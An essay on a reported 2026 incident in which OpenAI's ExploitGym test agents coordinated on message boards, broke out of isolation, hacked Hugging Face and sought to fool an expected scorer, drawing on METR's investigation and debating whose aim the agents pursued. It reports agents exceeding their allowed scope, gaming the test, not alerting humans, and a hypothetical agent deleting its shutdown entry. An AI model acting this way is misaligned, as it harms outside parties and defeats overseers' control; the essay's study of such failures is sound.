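In July 2026 OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each of the benchmark's 898 tasks requires an agent to retrieve a hidden piece of text by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but some began leaving messages where others could find them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got into its production systems and downloaded private code.

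To find out what the agents were seeking, METR examined 100 that joined during the busiest hour. The written reasoning of 97 showed an interest in the scorer, the program that would mark their work. About 60 seemed mainly to want to understand or reach the scorer, while about 30 seemed mainly to want solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden text without using the specified flaw. But they believed the scorer would read their records and reject an answer obtained this way, so they looked for a way to fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents attacked another company to get past the check they expected, when they could have submitted their answers days earlier and received full marks.

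Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few held back, including one that declined to take part and another that vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). But METR searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of these agents alerted anyone.

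People had set up much of the situation. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, according to a passage of its report quoted by CyberScoop. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

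Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. These make up 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

OpenAI's staff also had some warning. On 27 June an alert led them to agents using an earlier message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed a shared service. OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet.

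The attack is better established than the motives. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the records, and didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail. What a model writes before it acts is also imperfect evidence of why it acts.

The agents were certainly pursuing an end that OpenAI hadn't intended, but it is less clear that they were hard to correct. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and some of the remaining agents merely noted that their passwords had stopped working. But OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity until 19 July, eleven days after the new board appeared. The agents were wayward while the people in charge didn't understand what was happening, which is a weaker kind of waywardness than resisting every attempt at control.

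### Whose aim it was

Several commentators rejected the idea that AI had gone rogue. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* argues that details in the August reports count against it, and Alan Woodward, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, denied that this was "really running amok". An opinion article in CyberScoop blamed the institutional set-up: "OpenAI built a smart model but forgot to build a smarter room." Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, warned that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

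A labour theorist can turn these objections into a fuller account. OpenAI competes with other firms, so it wants persistent models and needs test results to show how good they are. The agents then pursued the test result. In his lecture, Pasquinelli quotes the economist Ramin Ramtin's argument that under capitalism the measure of a technology is "translated into technical features", and a training reward is a very direct example. In *AI is Capital*, Dean (2026) goes further and identifies the model with capital, which she describes as "acephalous", or headless. On this reading, the aim belongs to the firm and the competition around it, and the agents only carry it out.

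The agents organised themselves rather like a workshop. One coordinated hundreds of others, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for others that had little time left and pressing them to run experiments that might ruin their own chances of passing. Together the agents were something like Marx's collective worker without any human members. OpenAI believes that their cooperation developed out of its training with an official tool that lets agents delegate work.

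This explains well where the aim came from, but an aim can have outside causes and still belong to the one who pursues it. A woman may want to be a surgeon because her parents praised her for good marks and her school was competitive, but becoming a surgeon is still her ambition. Marxists have a particular reason to accept this. They think capitalism shapes what workers want, including higher wages, but they don't conclude that a strike for higher wages is the employer's project.

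Some systems pursue somebody else's aims. A thermostat set to 18 degrees heats the room to 18, and if the householder turns the dial to 20, it heats the room to 20. One way to decide whose aim a system is pursuing, then, is to check whether it follows the new instruction when the person changes it. OpenAI told the agents to use only the specified flaw. They discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it, so they weren't simply carrying out OpenAI's instructions.

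The labour theorist's best answer is that OpenAI rewarded one thing and asked for another. If a bank tells its staff to put customers first but pays them for every account they open, it should expect them to open accounts that nobody requested, and it is responsible when they do. Similarly, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", but that description leaves out the company's own part, which its technical report covers. But to stop the unrequested accounts, a manager still has to deal with what the staff are now trying to do, and repeating the original instruction won't be enough.

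During the incident, some agents also behaved in ways that the wish for a high score doesn't explain. Some shared information with the others when doing so could no longer help with their own tasks. One still had a lot of time left when it came under pressure to end its run for an experiment, and it wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." OpenAI can plausibly trace this behaviour to training in teamwork, but the company wasn't asking for it and the test wasn't scoring it.

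### Needs, bodies and legal standing

An AI system can be wayward without having needs. The agents in the incident attacked a company, even though they were willing to end their own runs and showed little sign of an instinct for survival. The labour theorist may still be right that AI has no ends of its own, if that means ends that matter to the one who has them. An animal has such ends because it can starve, and finding food is good for it. A model doesn't get hungry, and there is no evidence in the incident that anything went well or badly for the agents in this sense.

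An agent can also acquire something that works like a need just from a goal that someone else assigned. The hypothetical agent, for example, deleted its shutdown entry to finish an overnight job.

A body seems even less important for control. Ilyenkov required either an independent machine civilisation or a humanlike body to call a machine a thinker, but the July agents had neither. A body would make an agent easier to stop, because people could lock it up, while software can run in several places at once.

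Another problem is that AI agents lack a person's social standing. A person's ends count as her own partly because other people hold her responsible for them, and she can make promises, own things and be sued. Ilia Kolochenko, the lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, expects the company that operates an agent to be fully liable for damage it causes, even if another company supplied the model. This agrees with the Marxist view that people shouldn't blame the machine for what its owner does.

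Liability doesn't settle who has ends, however. A shell company with no staff or business can own property and be sued, though it isn't pursuing anything. Many legal systems once denied standing to enslaved people, who plainly had ends of their own. Standing is a society's decision about how to treat someone or something, and a society can be wrong to grant it or wrong to deny it. Holding the operator liable is sensible because the operator can pay damages and take precautions, but the verdict doesn't determine what the agent does next.

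### What evidence would separate the two readings

The labour theorist and the critic agree that people caused the aim, but they can make different predictions about whether it will persist in a new setting. It should disappear if it belongs to the firm's tests and incentives, and persist if training has left it in the model.

After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym, with and without the software and standing instructions that surround the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI reports that the tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when they are included. This strongly supports the view that the setting matters, although the figure is the company's own, about its own product, and "can fall" suggests that the reduction isn't always so large.

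People also behave differently in different settings. The opinion article in CyberScoop compares the agents with the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's 1961 experiments, whose willingness to give someone what they thought were electric shocks depended on how he arranged the situation. The comparison supports the case for better arrangements, but it doesn't show that the agents lacked aims, since Milgram's volunteers had aims of their own.

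A better experiment would change the training as well as the setting. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, closing every loophole they could find for one copy and leaving them open for the other. They could then give both copies new kinds of work, with no score and an easy way to report that a task is impossible. If the copies behaved alike, the setting would be the better explanation. If only the copy that had exploited loopholes kept looking for a scorer to fool, training would have given it an aim it carried from one job to the next.

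Researchers should also check whether an agent finds a new route when they block the old one, because a mere habit would stop working. The July agents seem to pass this test, since they found another way out after OpenAI's repair. But OpenAI had trained the internal model while an earlier message board and a route to the internet were available. The agents may partly have been repeating something they had learnt, so a convincing test would need obstacles unlike any in their training.

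It would also be useful to tell agents truthfully, partway through a run, that they had already passed. An agent seeking the score should stop, while one that had come to value the group's project might continue. If developers retrained a model to stop cheating, they would have to test it in situations unlike the retraining, because a model that behaved well only where it had learnt to expect a check would still be wayward.

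The labour theorist's claim about competition needs a separate test. Pasquinelli says that machines could embody different social relations in a different mode of production. A public laboratory with no rivals and no product to sell could train agents on the same kinds of task, also using automatic scores. If its agents cheated much less than a company's, competition would be an important part of the explanation. If they cheated just as often, competition would explain only why companies rush to build these systems. The cheating would come from rewarding a measurable substitute for what people want, which a socialist laboratory might also have to do.
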